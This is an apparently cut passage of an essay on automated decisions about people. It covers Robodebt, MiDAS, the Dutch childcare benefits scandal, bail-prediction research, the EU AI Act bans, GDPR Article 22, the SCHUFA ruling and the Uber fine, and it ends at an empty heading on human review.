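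Recipients used the new evidence to challenge the 2021 settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). The government will also pay up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs. It admits no liability under the settlement terms (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). About 125,000 people registered (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). They will get about A$3,200 each on average if the company that funded the lawsuit receives the A$71.25 million it sought. The law firm running the payments expects to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, almost 12 years after the online system's full launch.

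The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which in March 2026 found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* gives the outcome for all six). One, a former deputy secretary, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other, a former general manager, had intentionally misled officials in another department who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015 (Kate Chaney, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026). The NACC made no corruption finding against Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed.

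### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud using a system called MiDAS. The Contrarian reports that 93% of the system's flags proved wrong and that the state paid US$20 million. The error figure comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 fraud findings that the software made without staff between 2013 and 2015, so it doesn't cover cases in which staff took part.

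Software that looks for something as rare as fraud will raise many false flags, as in the earlier benefits example. MiDAS treated its flags as findings of fraud, with penalties of up to four times the disputed benefit. The missing safeguard was a requirement that a person review the evidence before the agency accused anyone.

Software had a smaller role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to pay part of the cost themselves. For years, the tax office demanded the whole year's benefit back from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share. A parent who had received €12,000 could owe all of it because of a missing €500 payment. Officials believed the law required this, and the highest Dutch administrative court agreed until October 2019.

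The tax office also used a risk model that learned from earlier cases and selected applications for officials to check. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the office €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. But the model did not decide how much parents had to repay, and officials also pursued families without it. In one investigation, they stopped benefits for parents who used the same childcare agency without first establishing what each family had done. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of those families.

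The parents needed both a test for discrimination before the office used the model and a power to limit each demand to the amount in doubt. Even if the office had never used the model, any parent whom officials caught with a missing payment would have faced the same ruinous demand. If the law had allowed smaller demands, a missing receipt would have cost foreign parents far less, but the model would still have singled them out for checks. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticised the government, parliament and the courts, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

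### Was the algorithm to blame?

News reports have often blamed Robodebt on software. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, for example, attributes the false debts to "a faulty automated algorithm". The online system did have its own faults. It sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when an employer's name differed between two records.

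The main error, though, was a division that anyone could do on paper. Staff used averages to raise debts in a manual version of the scheme from July 2015, more than a year before the full online launch. The software then applied the same rule, as its designers intended.

Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blames the failure on people's poor judgement about what the machine could do. This is closer to the truth, but it understates the fault of the officials who had read the legal advice. They concealed the problem, and others failed to ask obvious questions about it.

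Automation is still part of the explanation because it made a scheme of this size practical. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, the planned 866,857 reviews would have taken about 43 years. Officers examining each file could also have noticed when someone had worked for only half the year.

Adding a person back was not enough, because it changed neither the rule nor the evidence. In early 2017 the minister required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, but over the next three financial years the department still used averaging in 52% to 66% of debt calculations.

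## Whether some decisions should stay with people

The case for delegating decisions to software starts with the fact that people make bad decisions too, as they did in the manual version of Robodebt. Two judges may treat the same defendant differently, and a caseworker with hundreds of files is slow and fallible. Even critics of automation accept much of this. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, and adds that it can be arbitrary because someone who decides by intuition never has to spell out a goal.

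If software makes fewer mistakes than people do, refusing to use it also harms people, although the victims are harder to identify. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) recounts how, in 2018, public pressure led Flint, Michigan, to abandon a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found defective pipes far less often, so more of those pipes stayed in the ground while crews dug up sound ones.

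### The bail study

Millions of times a year, American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The choice depends on a forecast of what the defendant would do if free. This makes these decisions a good place to compare people with software. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) makes that comparison using about 750,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. The model in the study estimated risk from the charge and the defendant's criminal record and age, but not race. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so "crime" in the paper mainly means failing to return.

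In simulations, using the model instead of judges to decide which defendants to jail could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed. Alternatively, it could reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without changing the amount of crime.

Court records show whether a released defendant returned to court, but nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). The data come from the same decisions that the new system should improve. A bank has the same problem with the loan applicants it refuses.

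Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided having to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of another 100. New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the two groups should be similar. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour they know, and remove the ten the model rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the stricter judge released. If fewer of the first group miss court, the model's selection was better. The model did better than the judges in such comparisons.

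This method can only test a policy of jailing more people. To estimate the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed, the authors had to assume that those people would behave like released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have jailed a man because of something missing from his file, such as a threat he made in the courtroom, and released defendants with similar files would then predict his behavior poorly. The 24.7% and 41.9% figures rely partly on this assumption, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

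Judges may also care about outcomes the model doesn't predict. A policy that reduced missed court dates but led to more violence would be no improvement. The authors checked for this and found that every category of crime, including violent crime, could fall while racial disparities in jailing also shrank. They did not test the policy in a court, where judges could still overrule the model. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

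Later work on New York's judges reaches a similar but more modest conclusion. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from a defendant's characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share may be much higher, but the estimate doesn't show that every judge predicts badly. A court might gain a lot by changing how only some judges decide.

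### Judgment on a person's own circumstances

More accurate forecasts don't justify automating a decision that shouldn't rest on a forecast. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. They also argue that relying on what can be counted changes the decision. For example, when Louisiana let the TIGER score bar a parole hearing, it replaced the question of whether a prisoner has reformed with an estimate of how often men with his record reoffend.

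A related objection is that people deserve to be judged as individuals. The loan applicant who scored 12% could say that the bank has learned how other people behave and is holding it against her. Huq replies that human decisions also rest on generalisations, often cruder ones. A model can use any relevant information reasonably available, while a loan officer may go by the applicant's neighbourhood. So the objection isn't a general reason to prefer human decision-makers. It is strongest when the decisive fact is missing from the data but the applicant could still tell a person about it, for instance that she has just signed a contract for a better job.

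Huq finds a narrower version more persuasive. Statistical evidence can be good enough to predict what someone will do, but it is a poor basis for blaming him for something in the past, because it would be the same whether or not he had done it. Huq explains this with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Both beliefs are reasonable, but if the screen had been another colour, the friend's would probably have been different, while the owner's, which rests on statistics, would have been the same.

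Robodebt made this mistake when it used an average to establish what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. A fraud score would have the same defect even if 90% of its flags were right. Huq treats the problem mainly as a loss of deterrence, since people have less reason to behave well if the penalty doesn't depend on what they did. He then says deterrence is the state's interest, so the individual has little to complain about. That seems wrong. If an agency labels an honest claimant a cheat because of what similar claimants do, she has her own complaint, which doesn't depend on anyone else's incentives.

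### Someone who must answer for the decision

Defenders of human decisions also say that somebody must be answerable for them. A judge can be identified and her decisions appealed to a higher court, whereas someone harmed by a digital product often struggles to find out whom to hold responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, enforcing a right can require identifying the responsible organisation, proving what it did, perhaps proving intent, and finding a court that will hear the case.

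But people choose a model's data, target and threshold, so there is always someone who could answer for those choices. Huq similarly argues that designers settle the reasons for a machine's decision long before it affects anyone, which can protect people from an official's whims. Many human decisions, such as the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals, come with no reasons. Yet the designers' reasons only justify having the rule. They don't explain why the loan applicant scored 12%, and she may have no way to question the people who wrote the rule.

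Keeping a human decision-maker doesn't guarantee accountability. Robodebt had ministers, department heads and compliance officers, and officials still hid the legal advice for years. Accountability requires a named person with the power to stop the system and a duty to disclose how it works. A deployer can meet that requirement whether or not a person decides each case.

### Predictions that better data will not fix

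Wang and colleagues criticize what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. The definition covers a college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not one that admits everyone above a certain test score or uses a model that imitates admissions officers. COMPAS and the health-care software that predicted cost also meet the definition, but Robodebt doesn't because it applied a fixed rule to past income.

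The paper makes seven objections, and the project's summary, by Wang and colleagues, gives an example of each. Better data could help with some objections more than others, with an assessment of each in the last column below.

| Objection | Example | Would better data help? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | Higher bail, based on predicted reoffending, can make reoffending more likely | No |
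| The model predicts the wrong thing | Health costs in place of health needs | Often |
| The training data come from a different population | A bail score trained on 300 jurisdictions and used in places with far less violence | Yes |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A hospital tool for predicting sepsis performed much worse than advertised | Up to a point |
| Performance differs between groups | Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool after criticism of a similar one for racial bias | Partly |
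| A proper appeal process uses up the savings | Dutch parents had no effective way to challenge wrong data | No |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed kidney score would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young | No |

Some of these are faults of particular products. The Public Safety Assessment, the bail score in the third row, used 1.5 million cases, but violent reoffending was more than ten times rarer in some places that adopted it than in its training data. Its thresholds were badly wrong in those places, and courts detained too many people. Local data and a correction for the base rate could fix much of that. Epic, which makes the sepsis tool, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Vendors'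 claims need checking, but a weak product doesn't prove that a better one is impossible.

The first objection is the most serious, because it applies even if every prediction is correct. In an earlier article, Kleinberg and others argued that many policy problems need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and taking the umbrella won't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues answer that few real decisions are like this, and say they found no case where someone could identify the best action without knowing what causes what. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a larger group that includes Wang and all three colleagues, also observe that developers design many of these systems to make predictions.

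Bail decisions depend on prediction more than most decisions do, as long as the only choices are release and jail. A defendant in jail can't miss court, so the judge mainly needs to know what he would do if released. Prediction is not enough when the court has a third choice, such as helping people attend. Some people miss court because they forget the date or can't get a lift. A model that predicts who will be absent doesn't show which of them would come if the court sent a text message or paid the bus fare, so it may recommend jail for someone who only needed that help.

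Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers while licensing 10% more of them. But the score depends on wealth and neighbourhood, and families move house to improve it. Teenagers who pass then drive less carefully because they believe they are safe, and those who fail can't tell why. The example is persuasive partly because an age limit and a driving test already work tolerably well. It is less relevant to bail or fraud checks, where someone has to single out individuals anyway.

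A simple formula could be an alternative to both a judge and a machine-learned model. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that, for a range of tasks, a well-designed formula that can be worked out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. An agency that used one could have most of the consistency of software, and the people it makes decisions about could check the calculation themselves.

The paper's evidence has limits. The authors reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 applications that might fit their definition, and examined eight especially consequential ones. They found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each. This shows that the flaws are common in prominent systems, but the authors didn't measure how people would have decided the same cases. In their summary, they also blame the Dutch scandal on the algorithm, although the tax office's all-or-nothing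 demands caused much of the harm. In the 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they make a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that it fails "on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

Both versions of the argument lead to a similar practical demand, that developers should have to show a tool is not harmful before anyone uses it. That is reasonable for a new system, but it would be more balanced if courts and agencies also had to publish the error rates, where measurable, of the people the tool would replace.

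### A right to a better machine

Huq draws the opposite conclusion from the same worries about flawed software. He argues that where a machine is suitable, people should have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which a court could enforce. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do and leaves most of the detail to later work.

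Huq's main test case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake. Huq says a single error doesn't prove that anyone wronged her, since every system makes errors, including criminal trials. He thinks it matters more whether the system was flawed and whether adding human reviewers would reduce the total number of errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* gives an example of how individual appeals could increase that total. If wealthy parents are the ones who challenge their children's low but correct grades, soft-hearted reviewers will replace those grades with wrong ones.

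This argument is good when applied to averages, but it doesn't deal well with mistaken records. Testing the system as a whole won't reveal the mistake in Taylor's file, just as it wouldn't reveal the one in the loan applicant's credit file. Correcting her file would take little effort, and there is no reason to think it would make other people's results worse. Huq's reply is stronger against letting an official replace a sound score with a hunch.

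He also doubts that people have an interest in taking part for its own sake. Criminal defendants usually speak through lawyers, so he thinks American law protects their choice of representative more than their personal involvement. But a lawyer can argue with a judge, which isn't possible with a score that a model has already produced.

Huq's position is more limited than his article's title suggests. He confines machine decisions to high-volume predictions with plenty of past data, such as those in welfare, hiring and bail. He also acknowledges a dispute about whether software can predict violence by individuals. He thinks machines are unsuitable for questions about causes, anything with an ethical component, and outcomes that nobody can measure properly. His proposal therefore excludes most trials. Solove and Matsumi would presumably treat more decisions as ethical ones, since how much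 risk justifies jailing an unconvicted person is a moral question even if the risk is a number.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI. Article 5 lists them, and the original list has applied since 2 February 2025. Two of the bans concern scores like those in the earlier examples.

The ban on social scoring covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment of at least one of two kinds:

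- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from; or
- treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour or how serious it was.

The ban applies to companies as well as governments. A housing office would probably break it by using an AI score of tenants' behaviour on social media to move them down the waiting list. A bank normally would not break it by refusing a loan because of missed repayments, since the data and the decision both concern credit. The Act's preamble says the ban should not affect lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose.

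The ban on predicting crime covers AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to assess the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as behaviour or reliability. The preamble's examples of characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Under the preamble, people should be judged on what they have actually done, which is close to Huq's distinction between prediction and blame.

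This ban is narrow in three ways. The word "solely" means that a system that also uses objective facts about a crime may be lawful. The ban concerns individuals, so it generally doesn't cover software that predicts which streets will have burglaries. Wang and colleagues leave such software out of their critique for the same reason. The Act also exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

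The other original bans cover manipulating people or exploiting vulnerable people in ways that cause significant harm, and untargeted collecting of facial images to build recognition databases. They also cover software that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and biometric systems that infer sensitive traits such as race or political opinions. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrowly defined cases.

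It is less clear how the crime ban would apply to a bail model like the one in the New York study. The model works from personal data, so its output looks like profiling, but a charge and a criminal record are also evidence of specific events. Elsewhere, the Act regulates rather than bans tools that police use to assess the risk of reoffending, provided the assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling. A judge who weighs the score against the facts of the case therefore has a stronger position than one who follows it automatically. Wisconsin's highest court set a similar limit in Loomis, ruling that a risk score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. A judge who merely signed off on an outcome the score had already settled wouldn't satisfy either rule.

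## Which decisions the law covers

The EU's bans affect few systems. Most laws on automated decisions allow the software and give the affected person safeguards, such as an explanation or human review, but only if the decision meets a legal test. A decision that doesn't meet the test can be just as wrong and damaging, but the person has only the protections in other laws, such as the American right to reasons for a credit refusal. The tests differ mostly in how they treat decisions made partly by software and partly by a person.

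### The two conditions in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Both conditions need interpretation.

Because "solely" means without meaningful human involvement, a deployer can't avoid the rule by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them. According to a comparison of European and American rules on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles, one practical sign of rubber-stamping is that a reviewer formally makes the final decision but never departs from the software's recommendation. This isn't conclusive, because a reviewer may consider each case carefully and still agree with good recommendations every time. But a deployer that claims this should be able to show what else the reviewer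 read and how long the review took.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for instance by ending a benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. It sets no minimum amount, so refusing a €900 loan probably counts, though refusing to let someone pay for shoes in instalments is debatable. Whether a fraud flag has a significant enough effect depends on what the deployer does with it. Asking for another payslip probably doesn't, but stopping someone's payments does.

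Article 22 does not require the software to use AI. If a European agency billed people as Robodebt did, with no officer looking at the file, its decisions would meet both conditions.

A deployer may still make such a decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, as an online lender might argue about instant loans;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable protections, as a tax law might for detecting evasion; or
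- the person has given explicit consent.

A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The contract exception is the most useful to companies and the hardest to define. Regulators have read "necessary" strictly, so a company has to consider whether a less intrusive method would do. A bank that employs loan officers would struggle to show that it needs a computer to decide on a €900 loan. A lender that promises an answer within seconds has a better argument, though the fact that it chose to make that promise weakens it.

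### When the score is already the decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies. The agency can then say that it only calculates a number, and the lender can say that its own staff decide. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023 in SCHUFA (case C-634/21), named after a large German credit agency.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to remove entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question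 to the Court of Justice.

The judges read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. They found that the process was "solely automated" because SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling. To assess the effect on the person, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. They concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

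The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its calculation to OQ. The lender would have to, but usually couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency arrived at the number. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

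The judgment sets no percentage for "draws strongly", which makes the phrase difficult to apply. Suppose two lenders buy the same score from an agency. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and the other reads their bank statements and refuses 55. The agency makes automated decisions about the first lender's applicants and probably not about the second's, although its software scored them all the same way. Its legal duties therefore depend on how lenders use its scores. It can ask them, but they may easily overestimate how much their own staff contribute to the decisions, as British employers in the ICO's inquiry did.

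Even so, the ruling places the duty on the company that can explain the score, and its reasoning isn't limited to credit. A vendor that ranks job applicants would seem to be making decisions too if employers rarely interview anyone below its cutoff.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In the SCHUFA case a lender claimed to make the decision, but in a later case about Uber the regulator found that no person had made some of the decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in France in 2020, when the human rights association La Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it on because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. It had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024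 for transferring data outside the EU, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority.

Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers whom it flagged for possible fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes temporarily and, according to the Dutch authority, sometimes permanently. The authority found that no human intervened in these decisions, CNIL reports. The authority considered the effect significant because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn anything from the platform.

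Uber disputes the decision. According to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made one permanent without human review. In saying this, Uber doesn't deny that software imposed the suspensions. A later review can shorten the harm, but it can't turn the original suspension into a human decision. Whether a short suspension is significant enough for Article 22 remains open. The answer should depend on how short it was, because a driver locked out for an hour loses a fare or two, while one locked out for a week may be unable to pay the rent.

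The regulator says a computer sometimes permanently deactivated drivers for low ratings, while Uber says it has never automated such decisions. Records of who opened each file, and what that person could change, would be the best evidence for either side.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The GDPR does make the number of people affected a factor in setting fines. But Uber's figure covers only low ratings in a single year, whereas the case concerns incidents from 2018 to 2022 and includes the fraud suspensions. The regulator calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, which explains how a modest number of drivers could lead to the second-largest GDPR penalty so far.

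Uber said in August that it would appeal. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse large European fines after years of litigation, so neither the amount nor the finding on ratings is settled. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### One loan refusal under five laws

Suppose the bank in the loan example has a clerk sign every refusal. The clerk sees that the woman's score is 12% and the limit is 10%, and she signs. She could overrule the software but never has. A colleague reads each file, telephones applicants and sometimes approves someone the software would refuse. The table shows how five laws would treat a refusal by each of them, ignoring for now where the bank is.

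| Law | What triggers it | Clerk who follows every score | Colleague who reconsiders each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Covered, and unlawful without an exception | Not covered |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Covered, and usually lawful with safeguards | Not covered |
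| EU AI Act | AI intended for a listed purpose, such as judging creditworthiness | Covered from 2 December 2027 | Covered from 2 December 2027 |
| California's privacy rules | Technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making | Meets the test from 2027, but an exemption for bank data probably applies | Does not meet the test |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Output that "materially influences" a consequential decision | Probably covered from 2027 | Probably covered from 2027 |

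The first row assumes that the bank calculates its own scores. If it buys them from an agency, that agency may also be making a decision under SCHUFA, depending on how strongly the bank as a whole relies on the scores.

**The United Kingdom** kept the European test but changed the rules for decisions that meet it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Article 22A requires deployers to consider how far they used profiling to reach a decision when they judge whether a person was meaningfully involved. Article 22B keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data. For most other decisions, deployers no longer have to rely on the old exceptions for contracts, laws or consent, but they must provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the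 result. Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect. A British bank may therefore refuse the woman automatically, provided that she can challenge the refusal.

The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the deployer is making the decision and determines whether these articles apply. Intervention happens afterwards, when the affected person asks someone to review the decision. The clerk's signature is only a formality and doesn't count as involvement, so the woman gains the right to intervention by somebody with the authority to change the result. Spot checks by the bank don't satisfy that right, because she must be able to start the review herself. It is less clear whether she would have a claim against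 a credit agency in Britain, because the SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit and British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

Under **the AI Act**, coverage depends mostly on what a system is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring and management of workers, access to public benefits, pricing of life and health insurance, emergency triage, education, policing, migration and the courts. A system on the list can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome, but not if it profiles people, as credit scoring does. A credit-scoring system is therefore covered however carefully the clerk reviews its scores. This test is also easier to apply than Article 22, because a regulator can usually tell what a system is for before it is used, but would have to be inside the bank to see how carefully a clerk reviews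 the scores.

A test based on purpose has its own gaps. The Act applies only to AI, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's averaging. The Act's entry on credit also leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud, and Colorado excludes some fraud prevention too. These exemptions are odd because fraud is rare enough for most flags to be false. Article 22 has no general exemption for fraud detection, and fraud suspensions were a large part of the Uber case.

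The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products such as lifts or toys from 2 August 2028, according to Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission wanted technical standards and other support to be ready first. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, approved the law on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). Anyone refused a loan before December 2027 will have to rely on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

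**California** comes close to the European test in practice. Under its rules, a person's involvement counts only if she reviews the output, knows how to use it and has the authority to change the decision. The clerk has the authority but doesn't really review anything, so the software substantially replaces her. Yet the woman would probably gain little, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data that banks handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. A job applicant is more likely to be covered, although many hiring tools are exempt from the duty to let people opt out. According to Mondaq, the duties to give notice, provide access and assess risks still apply to those tools. The exemption lapses if the tool doesn't work for its purpose, measures something unrelated to the job or discriminates.

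**Colorado** has the broadest test of the five for decisions in which a person takes part. The test in SB 26-189, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, is whether the system's output materially influenced the decision. Even genuine, independent review doesn't necessarily take a system out of scope. The colleague who telephones applicants starts from the score, so her refusals are probably covered too, assuming the new law includes lending as its predecessor did. Connecticut's new rules on employment software use the similar idea of a "substantial factor" in the decision.

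The two desks show the problem with a test that depends on the absence of people. Suppose again that the woman's credit file includes somebody else's missed payment. The careful colleague reads the file, believes it and refuses her. Article 22 gives her no right to contest the decision, because a person really made it, but an applicant at the clerk's desk does have that right. Other parts of the GDPR still let her ask to see her data and have errors corrected, but nobody has to reconsider the loan. Colorado's test avoids this result.

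One argument for the narrower test is that nearly every office decision now involves some software, and a rule that covered all of it would require notices and procedures in many cases where the software hardly mattered. The word "materially" is meant to exclude these cases, but nobody knows yet how strictly American regulators will read it. The European test also gives a bank a reason to have its clerk really review decisions, which is good if her review improves them. If she reviews conscientiously but relies on the same faulty data, the applicant loses a right without getting a better decision.

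The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. This applies whether a person or a machine imposed the restriction, so nobody has to prove how much thought a moderator gave it before the user is owed reasons. The platform must also disclose any part that automation played. Credit and benefits law could likewise require explanations and appeals whether a person or a machine made the decision, and consider human involvement only when determining whether automation is allowed at all.

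### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed two laws, both called the Digital Omnibus, in the name of simplification. One became law and postponed the AI Act's dates, and the other would amend the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the package, describes the GDPR proposal as changing Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions.

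In principle, "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" cover the same decisions if the conditions are the same. The wording still matters because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the court in SCHUFA relied on Article 22 being a prohibition. The Commission also wanted to change one of the conditions so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

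The Council resisted the first change and accepted much of the second. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Council's first compromise had removed the weakening of Article 22. In April, an explanatory note to the second compromise, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the article would remain a prohibition with limited exemptions. But the second compromise also came with a recital (a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation) on what "necessary" means. Under the recital in the 21 May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company may automate a contract decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive.

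At present, the woman can argue that the bank should not have automated the decision, because the existence of loan officers shows that automation isn't necessary. Under the draft recital that argument would fail, and the only comparison required would be between one automated method and another. It is hard to think of a routine consumer loan that would then fall outside the exception. The prohibition would remain, but with much less force for contracts, and European law would move towards the British model. The woman would still have her rights to human intervention and to contest the refusal, since those apply whenever a company relies on the contract exception.

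A recital can't override the article, so the Court of Justice could still read "necessary" more strictly. Supporters of the change could answer that the present reading makes little sense for online credit, where a person could always decide in principle, only more slowly and at greater cost. That is a fair criticism of the word, but listing the kinds of contract for which automation is acceptable, with a limit on the amounts, would be better than keeping a necessity test and removing most of its content.

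The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary of the position, nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) mentions a change to Article 22. This is consistent with the Council having kept the prohibition, but short summaries could easily leave out a recital, so they don't show whether the May recital on necessity survived.

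Parliament seems inclined to protect the existing safeguards. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees produced a joint draft report that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The draft doesn't bind Parliament, which had not agreed its position by 10 November, when Lewis Silkin published its summary. Negotiations with the Council can begin only once Parliament has a position, and EU leaders want to finish them by the end of 2027. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the current Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

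## Human review and whether it works

Article 22 of the GDPR does not protect a loan applicant if a bank employee takes a meaningful part in the decision. This exception makes sense only if the employee notices when the software is wrong and leaves its correct decisions alone. Studies of how judges, recruiters, bankers and admissions officers respond to software's advice give only limited support for this assumption.

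### What a reviewer needs

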